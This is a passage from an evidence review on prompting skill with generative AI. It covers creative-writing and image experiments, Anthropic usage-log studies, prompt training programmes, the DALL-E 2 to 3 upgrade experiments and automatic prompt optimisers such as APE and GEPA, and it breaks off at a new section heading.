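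The gap between people narrowed even more in a writing experiment. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

Access to five ideas raised stories' scores for novelty by 8.1 per cent and for usefulness by 9.0 per cent. Usefulness meant that a story suited its readers and could become a publishable book. The researchers had measured the writers' creativity beforehand by asking for ten words as different from each other as possible. The least creative writers gained most, and ratings of how well written their stories were rose by up to 26.6 per cent. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, and the two groups ended up about level.

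Writers in this experiment got an idea from the software whenever they asked for one, without writing a prompt, so the experiment can't measure prompting skill. It does show that AI can reduce differences in creative performance when using it takes no skill.

The stories also became more alike, which may help people who bring their own ideas. A later paper, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examined at which stage people should contribute those ideas. It divided story writing into planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. People did all of the work on some stories, GPT-4 Turbo (now an old model) did all of it on others, and on the rest a person took over one role from the model.

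Stories written entirely by AI scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for those written entirely by people. But they were far more alike. On a measure of diversity, where 0 would mean identical stories, AI scored 0.19 and people 0.53. The final versions of the mixed stories scored as follows:

| The person's role | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
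| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Stories with a human plan were about as creative as those written entirely by AI. The plan, in effect a prompt, had to be at least 60 words long and could set out the central conflict and main characters. The model kept most of it. Reviewers' comments made almost no difference to diversity because the model did little with them.

The planners were ordinary online participants with no special training, and their plans still made the stories more varied. This suggests that having a person write the plan helps, but it is weaker evidence that some people write much better plans than others. In a related result, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that as AI took on more of the creative work, stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction.

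### Choosing among outputs

Image generators often return several versions at once, and the user chooses which one to keep. Trained people could have their greatest advantage in making that choice, but there is little evidence for this.

Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether artists are better than laypeople at selecting images by showing participants four versions of each image and asking them to pick the one that best suited the task. Artists chose no better than laypeople, but the four versions had an average similarity above 0.9, so participants had few differences to judge.

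*Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a 2026 review, gives some reasons to doubt that choosing well is the most important skill. It describes an experiment on collaborative coding in which letting AI choose among the results did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions.

The review also covers Artbreeder, a website where users remix each other's images. Across 130,882 chains of remixes, users tended to pick plain, familiar-looking images to build on, although remixes of unusual images became more popular. If popularity was their aim, most users were evidently not choosing very well, so someone with better judgement might have gained an advantage.

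Even professionals only partly agree on what good judgement is. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals from Contra, the freelancer network that ran the study, judged advertisements, brand images, product videos, web pages and app designs made by recent models. They largely agreed about faults such as illegible text, but much less about visual appeal. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another said it looked cheap.

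Their agreement also depended on the stage of the work. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement on advertising images rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 at the finishing stage, when typography and other technical details mattered more. For web pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by then every model's page worked and the choice was a matter of taste.

Spotting faults is therefore a skill with fairly clear standards, which people can learn and employers can test. Taste is harder to rank, because the best choice among images without obvious faults depends on the client and the audience. A designer who suits one client may be wrong for another. *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), a paper on design education, argues that taste becomes more important when AI can produce ideas quickly and in large numbers. This is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to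 support it.

Better judgement is also worth more if buyers can see the difference. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from creative-writing programmes compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. A writer who corrects flaws that only other writers notice may therefore improve the text without making it more valuable to most readers.

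Careless prompting probably doesn't explain why the experts disliked the AI's writing. According to a companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), five doctoral students in English literature helped develop the writing prompts. The human writers' version included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The experts changed their minds only after the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, when they preferred the AI's writing in 62 per cent of comparisons.

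### What current image models leave to the user

The objection to the 2022 findings that image models no longer need modifiers is largely right for quality boosters such as "trending on artstation". Oppenlaender and colleagues report that version 6 of Midjourney needed fewer of them than version 5, and that some services now rewrite the user's prompt automatically. Their participants would be at much less of a disadvantage today for not knowing such phrases.

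Style vocabulary still helps users specify what they want. A model can turn "a knight" into an attractive picture, but that prompt doesn't specify that the client wants a linocut. Someone who has never heard of linocuts can describe the look or upload an example, so knowing the term mainly saves time.

Uploading a picture also replaces some of the visual analysis that the copying task required. The user still has to see what should change, and models don't always make the change cleanly. When Hopkins and colleagues asked for small corrections to product videos, the models often added new elements instead. Veo 3.1, Google's video model, scored 3.84 out of 5 for following the prompt at the ideas stage but 2.78 at the finishing stage. No model was best at all three stages of work in any of the five fields, so knowing which to use at each stage is useful, although that knowledge goes out of date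 with each release.

Software can help with corrections too. *GenTune* (2025) presents a tool that links parts of an image to the words in the prompt, so a designer can see what to edit. Professional environment designers rated the tool more effective for refining images than a version without its main features. Two studios used it on commercial projects for three days, and the designers said they spent much less time explaining their intentions to clients and directors. These are the designers' own impressions, but they suggest that even professionals had found it hard to tell which words in a prompt produced which results.

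Professionals judge AI-generated images mostly by criteria that people learned to apply long before image generators existed. For *TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' ratings of four recent image models, researchers first asked designers what they look for. The designers repeatedly mentioned mood and tone, visual hierarchy (what the eye notices first), colour harmony and typography.

Oppenlaender and colleagues sketched four futures for prompt engineering in 2022:

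- **An expert skill.** A small group of highly trained professionals knows the keywords, the settings and the quirks of the training data.
- **An everyday skill.** Most people can prompt, and do so for things like greeting cards and logos.
- **An obsolete skill.** Models understand what users want, and special wording becomes unnecessary.
- **A personal signature or a matter of curation.** Anyone can get good results, but a few people give their work a recognisable style, or adapt models to their taste with collections of images and texts.

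The future in which prompting skill becomes obsolete has largely arrived for quality boosters. Basic prompting has moved towards being an everyday skill, and by 2024 the researchers thought it would be hard to find participants as inexperienced as theirs had been. The fourth future seems to best describe what still distinguishes professionals, and the models trained on a single author's books are an example. The future in which prompting is an expert skill has proved least accurate in its original form. Experts still have an advantage, but it comes mainly from knowing about composition, typography or prose, which a beginner can't learn from a list of keywords.

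## How large are the skill gaps among ordinary users, and can training close them?

Most people who use generative AI ask a chatbot to draft an email, explain a contract or fix some code, rather than to make art. They often have no training in prompting. How much their skill varies, and how quickly the weaker users can catch up, matters in almost any office job.

### How researchers measure prompting skill

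A good test would give many people the same tasks and the same model, have judges grade the work without knowing who did it, and test everyone again months later. Because that is expensive and the models change in the meantime, researchers usually run cheaper studies.

| Measure | What researchers record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scored prompts | How well a prompt matches a list of good qualities | Whether the model's output gets better |
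| Task results with the model held fixed | Whether the output passes a test | Skill at choosing the task and the model, and whether the skill carries over to other work |
| Usage logs | What people do in real conversations | What happens to the output afterwards, and everyone who has stopped using the model |
| Self-report | What people believe about their own skill | Whether they are right |

Self-reports are the easiest evidence of prompting skill to collect, but the least trustworthy. Fan and Liu surveyed 234 students for *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026). Between 66 and 72 per cent agreed with each of five statements about being able to prompt well. The statement about refining a prompt after seeing the first answer got the most agreement, but a survey can't show whether the refined prompts worked better.

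People can misjudge their own productivity even straight after a task. Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, asked programmers to build software with ChatGPT and then rate their productivity. Six used a prompt template containing solved examples, and their code passed 48 per cent of the tests on average. Six others used a template that told the model to explain its reasoning, and their code passed 33 per cent. Yet the second group rated its productivity slightly higher, at 66 out of 100 against 62.

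Self-reported time savings have the same weakness. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Skill may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic's employees also do different work from most people and have good reason to be enthusiastic about the product.

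### Do experienced users get better results?

Usage logs offer much larger samples. For its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from about a week in February. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

Experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Some of this gap arose because they brought different tasks. Among users doing the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the researchers also adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation (work, study or personal).

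The summary of the same report gives experienced users a "10% higher success rate". This is almost certainly a relative difference, which sounds bigger than the same gap stated in percentage points. If newer users succeed 50 per cent of the time and experienced users 55 per cent, the gap is 5 percentage points, but the experienced users' rate is 10 per cent higher. The same passage mentions a "6% higher education level" in these users' prompts, which only makes sense as a relative difference in years of schooling.

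The relative figure is still a little puzzling. It implies that newer users succeed about half the time, but *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) put the success rate for all users at 67 per cent in November 2025. From that base, a gain of 5 points would be an increase of 7 to 8 per cent. The figures in points are safer to use. With an advantage of 4 points, someone who brings 25 tasks to Claude succeeds with one more of them than a newer user would.

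Practice may not have caused even this. People who signed up early are more likely to be programmers or other technical users, who may have been better from the start. Those who got poor results are also more likely to have left the data. Suppose that half of all new users succeed 75 per cent of the time, the other half succeed 55 per cent of the time, and nobody improves. New users will average 65 per cent. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the people who remain will average about 68 per cent, 3 points more than the newcomers. Comparing people on the same tasks doesn't remove this problem.

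Success rates could also understate experienced users' skill, if those users bring harder versions of the same tasks. For every additional year that people had used Claude, their prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand.

Another weakness is that Claude rated success from the conversation alone, which doesn't show whether a client later accepted the text or whether the code ran on the user's computer. Appel and colleagues, who introduced the measure, checked it against a researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations and consider it accurate in direction but not exact.

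The results are consistent with learning by doing, as Anthropic argues, but they can't show how much of the gap is due to it. They also show little about how much individuals differ. Some people have probably used Claude for two years without thinking about their prompts, and some newcomers were probably good at prompting on their first day. The gap between the best and worst users could therefore be far larger than 4 points.

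### Do sophisticated prompts get better answers?

Appel and colleagues also had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each response. The averages for prompts and responses were closely correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. They think this suggests that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

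The correlation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It compares places, and a country where most users are programmers will have technical prompts and technical responses on average, whether or not rewording a request changes the response one person gets. The subject of a conversation also affects both the prompt and the response. A pharmacist who asks how two drugs interact will write a technical question and get a technical answer, and using longer words in the question wouldn't make the answer more useful.

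Nor is an answer better because it takes more schooling to read. The success rates in the same report make this clear:

| Type of conversation | Schooling needed for the prompt | Schooling needed for the response | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing everyday life | 9.1 years | 9.4 years | 78% |
| Developing software | 13.8 years | 13.8 years | 61% |
| All conversations | 12.2 years | 12.2 years | 67% |

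Software requests had more sophisticated prompts and a lower success rate, most likely because the work is harder. Countries with more sophisticated prompts also had lower success rates. Among US states, more sophisticated prompts went with higher success rates, but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences.

The wording of a question may still have a real effect on the answer. A model that matches the user's level will give a simplified answer to a simply worded question, and someone who needed the full version may not realise it was available. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to vary the wording of the same request, as in the experiments on politeness, roles and missing information.

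### Is working with AI a separate ability?

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) argue that people who do well with AI have a distinct skill, not just high general ability. They call this skill AI interaction competence, and it consists of writing precise prompts, filtering and checking the output, and refining it over several rounds.

Their experiment involved 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students had to learn about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use textbooks, videos, help from other students or anything else except language models. Everyone then took a 28-question multiple-choice exam. The ChatGPT group scored 56 per cent on average and the other group 48 per cent.

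Students with high AI interaction competence benefited more from ChatGPT than those with low competence. Among students who knew little about the subject at the start, those with high competence gained much more. Students with high grades or more prior knowledge of the subject didn't benefit significantly more than other students.

This is the most direct evidence here for a separate skill, but it has a serious flaw. Anand and Idan first say that students rated their own competence in a survey before the experiment. Later they say they inferred it from students' behaviour, without making clear which behaviour. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm for AI. The choice of topic adds to the problem, because people who use language models a lot may find it easier to learn how they work.

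The exam also measured what students had learned, not the quality of what they produced with ChatGPT. A student who learns well from a chatbot may not be as good at using it to produce a usable report. Twenty students in the group without ChatGPT dropped out before the exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025). They estimated people's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with an AI model, and found that the two were distinct. People who were better at taking another person's perspective did better with AI, but not when they worked alone. This may be because someone who can picture what a colleague doesn't know will also notice what a prompt leaves out.

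The artists in the image experiment seemed to owe their advantage to their training in art, while prior knowledge made little difference for the Texas students. These findings are compatible because describing a picture draws on what the user already knows about pictures, whereas the students were using ChatGPT because they didn't know the subject yet.

### What successful users do differently

Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of skill in 9,830 conversations for its *AI Fluency Index*, published in February. It started from a list of 24 good habits, 11 of which an observer can see in a conversation. They include stating a goal, giving examples, checking facts and building on an answer instead of accepting it.

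Users built on earlier answers in 85.7 per cent of the conversations. These conversations contained 2.67 of the other habits on average, compared with 1.33 in the rest, and users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in them. Longer conversations probably explain some of the difference, because they give people more chances to show each habit. The researchers didn't measure whether the work turned out better. Anthropic also found that experienced users went back and forth with Claude more often and were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction.

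Many users seem weakest at checking Claude's output. In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. In these conversations, users gave more instructions than in the others but did less visible checking.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced a document, app or code |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
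| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |

Polished output may make people less suspicious. If so, they will miss errors that are hard to spot in well-written text, such as the unwanted promise about future prices in the coffee roaster's email. But there are more innocent explanations. Programmers usually test code by running it, which doesn't show up in the conversation, and facts matter less in a page layout than in a legal analysis.

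Hyun and colleagues did measure results in their coding experiment with 36 programmers, each of whom received one of four prompt templates. Half used free versions of ChatGPT and half used paid versions, which ran stronger models such as GPT-4o. Twelve people worked on short, self-contained problems, and ten of them passed every test. The other 24 had 70 minutes to build two small applications whose parts depended on each other. The best of them passed 121 of the 228 tests and the worst passed 16.

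The gap between users was therefore small on simple problems and very large on complicated ones. When a model can solve a problem from its description, the user has little to contribute. When the work has many connected parts, the user has to decide what to build first, which error to fix next and what information to give the model.

The six most successful people on the applications divided their time differently from the others. They spent about 20 minutes on a first version and 50 minutes fixing it, while most of the others spent roughly half their time on the first version. When something failed, five of the six gave ChatGPT the code of the tests. A prompt of this kind might run:

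> The test for an empty basket fails with the error below. I've pasted the test and the Basket class. An empty basket should cost 0, with no error message. Change only this class, because the others pass their tests.

The prompt gives the model evidence of what went wrong, a standard for success and a limit on what it may change. People who added their own explanations to the pasted material passed 96 tests on average, compared with 77 for those who only pasted. Each group had only eight people, so the difference could be due to chance.

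All six of the top performers used paid versions of ChatGPT, so the model may have mattered as much as the user. The researchers considered people's preferences when assigning versions, and those who were used to paying may also have had more practice, though previous use of ChatGPT was not consistently associated with success. Other people with paid versions finished much lower, which suggests that a better model wasn't enough. But the experiment is too small to separate the effect of the model from that of the user, and Hyun and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

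The choice of template also mattered. People given solved examples did best on the applications, and the other three groups performed about equally. Templates that made ChatGPT ask questions or offer alternatives used up time, because people needed about 50 per cent more requests to finish each part of the program. The researchers wrote the templates, so anyone could copy this advantage. Dividing the time well may be harder to copy, and may partly be a result of success, since people whose first version came together quickly had more time left to fix it.

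### Does training improve the work or only the prompts?

Prompt Coach is a tutoring program for software developers. When a developer writes a prompt, it scores the prompt on eight qualities and asks about the weak points, for instance what the code should do if a list is empty. In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 professional developers at the consulting firm Accenture. Each wrote three prompts, spent an hour with the tutor and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without its help.

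The average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. Clarity was already good and didn't change, but the developers got much better at things they had tended to leave out:

| Quality of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Context | 56.6 | 69.9 |
| Error handling | 52.6 | 68.7 |
| Constraints | 50.5 | 66.5 |

Years of experience as a developer barely correlated with the starting score (r = 0.11). Mehra and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting is a separate skill, but in a group of 15 people, even a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

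The main difficulty is that the same language model, with the same instructions, both taught the developers and marked their prompts. They may have learned what this marker rewards. One of the tasks asked for a function that works out the difference in years between two dates. A developer who has just finished the training might write:

> Write a Python function that takes two dates and returns the number of complete years between them. The order of the dates shouldn't matter. If either date is invalid, raise an error. Include tests for leap years and for dates one day short of a full year.

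This prompt would probably score well for constraints, error handling and testability. It will produce better code if the developer wants to calculate people's ages. If the developer only wants to subtract one calendar year from another, the added rules will produce longer code that gives the wrong answer. The earlier finding that some programming problems went better with less precise descriptions suggests the same risk. Mehra and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so their experiment can't show whether the higher-scoring prompts were more useful.

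It also had no comparison group, so developers might have written fuller prompts the second time because they had practised. People in experiments with the image generator DALL-E improved over a session in this way, without any teaching. Randomly assigning training, as researchers did in an experiment with management consultants, would deal with this problem.

*The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did examine the finished work, and its results are much less encouraging. Journalists wrote short texts with a language model before and after training in prompt engineering, and experts in the subject and ordinary readers assessed the texts.

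After the training, the journalists felt more expert but found the model less helpful. The experts' assessments changed differently depending on the task's difficulty, and the readers' assessments were mixed across qualities such as clarity and engagement. In the 2024 version of the paper, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues describe the experts' task as judging accuracy, so by the experts' assessments, the training didn't reliably make the texts more accurate.

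Training could lower people's opinion of a model because they learn to spot its mistakes, or because careful prompting feels like extra work. Prompt Coach also added work, as nearly all of the developers agreed that they spent more time on their prompts afterwards. If improving quality takes up the time AI would have saved, it doesn't make anyone more productive.

Results are easier to judge when a computer can check them. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at Delft University of Technology in which 226 master's students, mostly in pairs, wrote prompts to guide a robot through a grid, visiting several points without hitting obstacles. A program followed the model's route and subtracted points for every broken rule, so a well-phrased prompt scored nothing unless the route worked.

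Before the workshop, the researchers tested how much a good hint could raise the score. On the hardest task, a prompt that only described the problem scored an average of 355 out of 1,000. Adding the directions from which to approach two of the points raised the average to 650. They ran each version only about ten times and the scores varied a lot, but the difference is large. A user could write this hint only after working out some of the route, so part of the planning was already done for the model.

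The students' results depended heavily on the model. On the easiest task, 19 per cent of their prompts produced a faultless route with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which doesn't reason before answering, compared with 56 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first. On the hardest task, 22 per cent succeeded even with the stronger model. The share of successful prompts can't show whether the students improved, because the tasks got harder as the workshop went on and there was no comparison group.

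In a questionnaire, 81.5 per cent of the students said the workshop had helped them a lot or a great deal to understand the differences between the two kinds of model. That is some evidence that they found the workshop useful, but they weren't tested on those differences.

### How quickly people learn, and what takes longer

People can change how they write prompts within minutes. In the Delft workshop, 49 per cent of the prompts for the weaker model on the easiest task spelled out the whole route. After the first discussion, the instructors explained that a short description was enough for the stronger model, and later they suggested hints and self-checks for difficult problems. By the last task, only 3 per cent of prompts gave a complete route, while 37 per cent named some points along the way and 40 per cent asked the model to check its work.

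The students were largely following the examples they had just seen, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But if people can pick up a technique by seeing it once, it won't set anyone apart for long, even if they never understand why it works. Avoiding the developers' omissions won't give anyone a lasting advantage either, because an hour was enough for most of them to start mentioning constraints and errors, and a checklist might have worked faster.

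More practice doesn't always help. In Anand and Idan's ChatGPT group, beginners who studied for four hours a day scored 37 per cent in the exam, compared with 38 per cent for those who studied for the normal three. Another group received an outline of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45 per cent, and their scores were closer together. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the outline seemed to help people with low AI interaction competence most.

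The outline showed the students what they could ask about, which beginners in any subject have trouble judging, but it taught them nothing about prompting. Anand and Idan also recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, which they write can raise the performance of the weakest users. Their experiment didn't test this, since none of the groups received such training.

The habits that seem to matter most are supplying the facts and limits of the task, testing the result early, and showing the model exactly what went wrong. Someone can learn each of these in an afternoon, but doing them well takes longer because it requires knowing which limits matter and what a correct result looks like. A new accountant can remember to ask a model to check a tax calculation, but may not notice that the model has applied the wrong rule.

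How much people remember is also uncertain. Mehra and colleagues tested their developers on the day of the training, the Delft workshop lasted 80 minutes, and the Texas students took their exam after three days of study. These experiments can show that people pick up new habits quickly, but not that they still use them a month later, when they are busy and nobody is scoring their prompts.

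## Do better models and automatic rewriting remove the advantage?

Users with good prompting habits can still lose their advantage as models change. Newer models no longer need some of the old tricks, such as asking them to think step by step, and software can rewrite a prompt or test many versions of it. But a better model may also act on details that an older one ignored, which would reward people who supply them. Eaman Jahani and colleagues measured both effects in two large experiments with image generators, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*.

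### Why a better model might narrow the gap

In their formula, introduced earlier, with model capacity θ, user skill *s* and a cost of *k* per unit of effort, a user who puts in the best amount of effort reaches a quality of

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

If one user has skill s₁ and a better one has skill s₂, the gap between them is

(k/θ) × (1/s₁ − 1/s₂)

Doubling the model's capacity therefore halves the gap. With *k* = 0.05, the numbers look like this:

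| Model's capacity | Quality with skill 0.5 | Quality with skill 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.931 | 0.056 |

This prediction depends on the shape of the formula, which caps quality at 1, so the better user soon has little left to gain. If quality were θ × *s*, with no ceiling, the same upgrade would double the gap, from 0.16 to 0.32. Jahani and colleagues also tried a formula without a ceiling, and the gap still narrowed, but that formula adds capacity and skill instead of multiplying them. They describe both of their formulas as illustrations.

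The formula also implies that people may use a better model to save effort. In the example, the best amount of effort for the user with skill 0.5 falls from 6.9 units to 5.2. At 6.9 units, that user would have reached a quality of 0.94 on the new model instead of 0.875. Jahani and colleagues wrote in an April 2025 draft that the best amount of effort rises with the model's capacity, but in the published version they claim only that it may change.

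### Copying a picture and designing a logo

In both experiments, participants used one of three randomly assigned image generators: DALL-E 2, the stronger DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

In the first experiment, in December 2023, each participant saw one of 15 pictures and tried to reproduce it. After excluding people who didn't finish or who kept repeating the same prompt, the researchers analysed 1,893 participants. They generated ten images from each prompt and used CLIP to measure how similar these were to the target, much as Eisenmann and colleagues did with their artists.

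In the second experiment, in mid-2025, the researchers analysed 1,857 people who had designed a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no correct logo to compare the designs with, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers used its choices to score each logo.

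People with DALL-E 3 got better images in both experiments, but their prompts were also about a quarter longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting afresh. To separate the model's effect from that of the prompts, the researchers reran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Any improvement over the original images had to come from the model, because the prompts were the same. The researchers then compared these new images with the ones DALL-E 3 users had made. Since both sets came from the same model, the remaining difference had to come from the prompts.

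| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the upgrade, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share of the gain from the better model | 51% | 93% |
| Share of the gain from changed prompts | 48% | 7% |

The 7 per cent for logos is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The shares for copying don't quite add up to 100 because the researchers estimated each one separately.

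The task probably explains much of the difference. Someone copying a picture can always add another true detail, and a model that handles details well will use it. A logo brief already names the required elements. Someone can add that the pine tree should lean left, but the client may like an upright one just as much. Extra detail also needed a capable model to be useful, since prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better on DALL-E 2 than prompts people had written for DALL-E 2.

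The 48 per cent figure is very imprecise. Judging by the reported p-value, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 90 per cent. For logos, the range is zero to about 16 per cent. The copying experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the prompts helped, but weak evidence that the changes accounted for half of the gain.

The 48 per cent is the average benefit of adapting to a new model, not a measure of how much users differ. Ordinary online participants achieved it in less than half an hour without teaching. If nearly everyone adapts this quickly, adapting is valuable but gives nobody a lasting lead. David Holtz, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *Study* that the best prompters "weren't software engineers" but people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language. The paper's main results don't compare occupations, but his remark fits the evidence that artists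 did well because they could describe pictures.

The upgrade improved weak results more than strong ones. DALL-E 3 raised the score for logos by about 1.07 at the 10th percentile, compared with 0.55 at the 90th. In the copying task, the gains in similarity were about 0.021 and 0.012. Most of this narrowing came from the model itself, and the benefit of changed prompts didn't differ significantly between the top and the bottom. However, these percentiles rank results, and a poor result can come from bad luck as well as low skill.

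DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are now old models, and the experiments cover only one upgrade. The participants also had to write every prompt in full, because the generators didn't remember earlier ones. In a conversation, a user can look at the first image and ask for a darker background, so the first prompt matters less. It's unclear whether this helps beginners more than experts, since the user still has to notice what needs changing.

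The judging of the logos is another weakness. People judged about 19,000 pairs but often disagreed about logos for the same brief. Agreement was frequently below 0.6, and sometimes around zero or lower, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-4.1 nano to judge the logos. A small model may overlook details that a client would pay for, so changed prompts could matter more for real logos than the 7 per cent suggests.

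### What a rewriter cannot know

In the copying task, automatic rewriting removed 58 per cent of the benefit of upgrading from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, while those with rewriting scored only 0.0069 higher. MIT Sloan describes this as a 58 per cent fall in performance, which overstates the loss, because only the improvement over DALL-E 2 shrank by that much.

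For logos, rewriting increased the benefit of the upgrade by 3.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jahani and colleagues write in their abstract that rewriting "can modestly improve performance" when it suits the task, a stronger claim than this result supports.

GPT-4 received the user's words but never saw the picture that the user was trying to copy. Suppose someone types:

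> A wooden chair against a white wall.

A rewriter that aims for attractive pictures might turn this into:

> A rustic oak chair with a woven seat against a whitewashed wall, in warm afternoon light, with a potted fern beside it.

The new prompt will probably produce a prettier picture, but it will be a worse copy if the target shows a plain pine chair and no plant. Because the rewriting is hidden, the user can't tell where the fern came from. Adding "no plants" to the prompt may remove it, but the next rewrite may add something else, such as a rug.

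Automatic rewriting is more useful when many different results would do, or when the missing words are easy to guess. It can give a beginner the names of styles and lighting effects that an experienced user would know. For the potter with the web shop, it could suggest mentioning whether the mug is dishwasher-safe. It couldn't supply the mug's £32 price or the fact that most buyers want a wedding present unless it had access to the shop's records. The potter's dislike of the word "unique" may not be written down anywhere.

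A rewriter can therefore replace knowledge of prompts much more easily than knowledge of what the user wants, so people whose main advantage is a list of good phrases stand to lose it.

### How prompt optimisers work

A rewriter usually changes a prompt once without checking whether the change helped, whereas a prompt optimiser tests its changes on examples and keeps the ones that work.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in the month of ChatGPT's release. APE gives a language model some inputs with the desired outputs, has it propose instructions that would produce them, then tests the instructions and picks the best. Its instructions matched or outperformed those written by people on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another. A year later, *Large Language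 Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the model previous prompts with their scores so that it can write better ones.

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, presented as a more efficient method, also gives the model a record of what went wrong. Suppose an online shop wants to sort customers' emails into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and has 200 old emails that its staff have already sorted. GEPA would go through roughly these steps:

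1. It runs a simple prompt, such as "Sort this email into refund, delivery or complaint", on a few of the emails.
2. It compares the answers with the staff's choices. The model has put "My parcel arrived broken and I want my money back" under deliveries, but the staff put it under refunds.
3. A language model receives the prompt, the answers and the errors, and writes a new version. It might add: "If the customer wants money back, choose refund, even if the cause was a delivery problem."
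4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few emails. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set.
5. It picks a candidate from the pool and revises that one in the same way. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the larger set.

The staff may never have written this rule down, but they followed it when they sorted the emails. GEPA gets its information about the task from examples like these sorted emails, which a one-off rewriter doesn't have.

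GEPA also revises prompts other than the one with the highest average score. A prompt with a poor average may contain a useful rule that the leader lacks, so GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt beats it overall. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small model, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when only the leader was revised.

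Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest improvement, from 38 to 69, was on questions that required two searches for documents. The original instruction for the second search was one line naming the inputs and output. GEPA's version was about a page long and included directions to look for whatever the first search had missed. A competent person would probably have written more than one line, so these gains don't show that GEPA is better than an expert.

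Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, found that much simpler software could do nearly as well as GEPA. Like APE, it proposes prompts from random examples and keeps the one that scores best, without analysing errors. On GPT-4.1 Mini it matched GEPA's average over six tasks with 55 per cent fewer test runs. The comparison used a single run, and GEPA kept a lead of 6 points on the questions that required two searches. Including the final test, GEPA cost about $11 per task on average and the simpler method about $8. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, also reduced testing, by generating 100 candidates and fully testing only 20. The resulting prompts scored up to 11.2 points higher than the starting prompt.

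### Optimisers against people, and against better models

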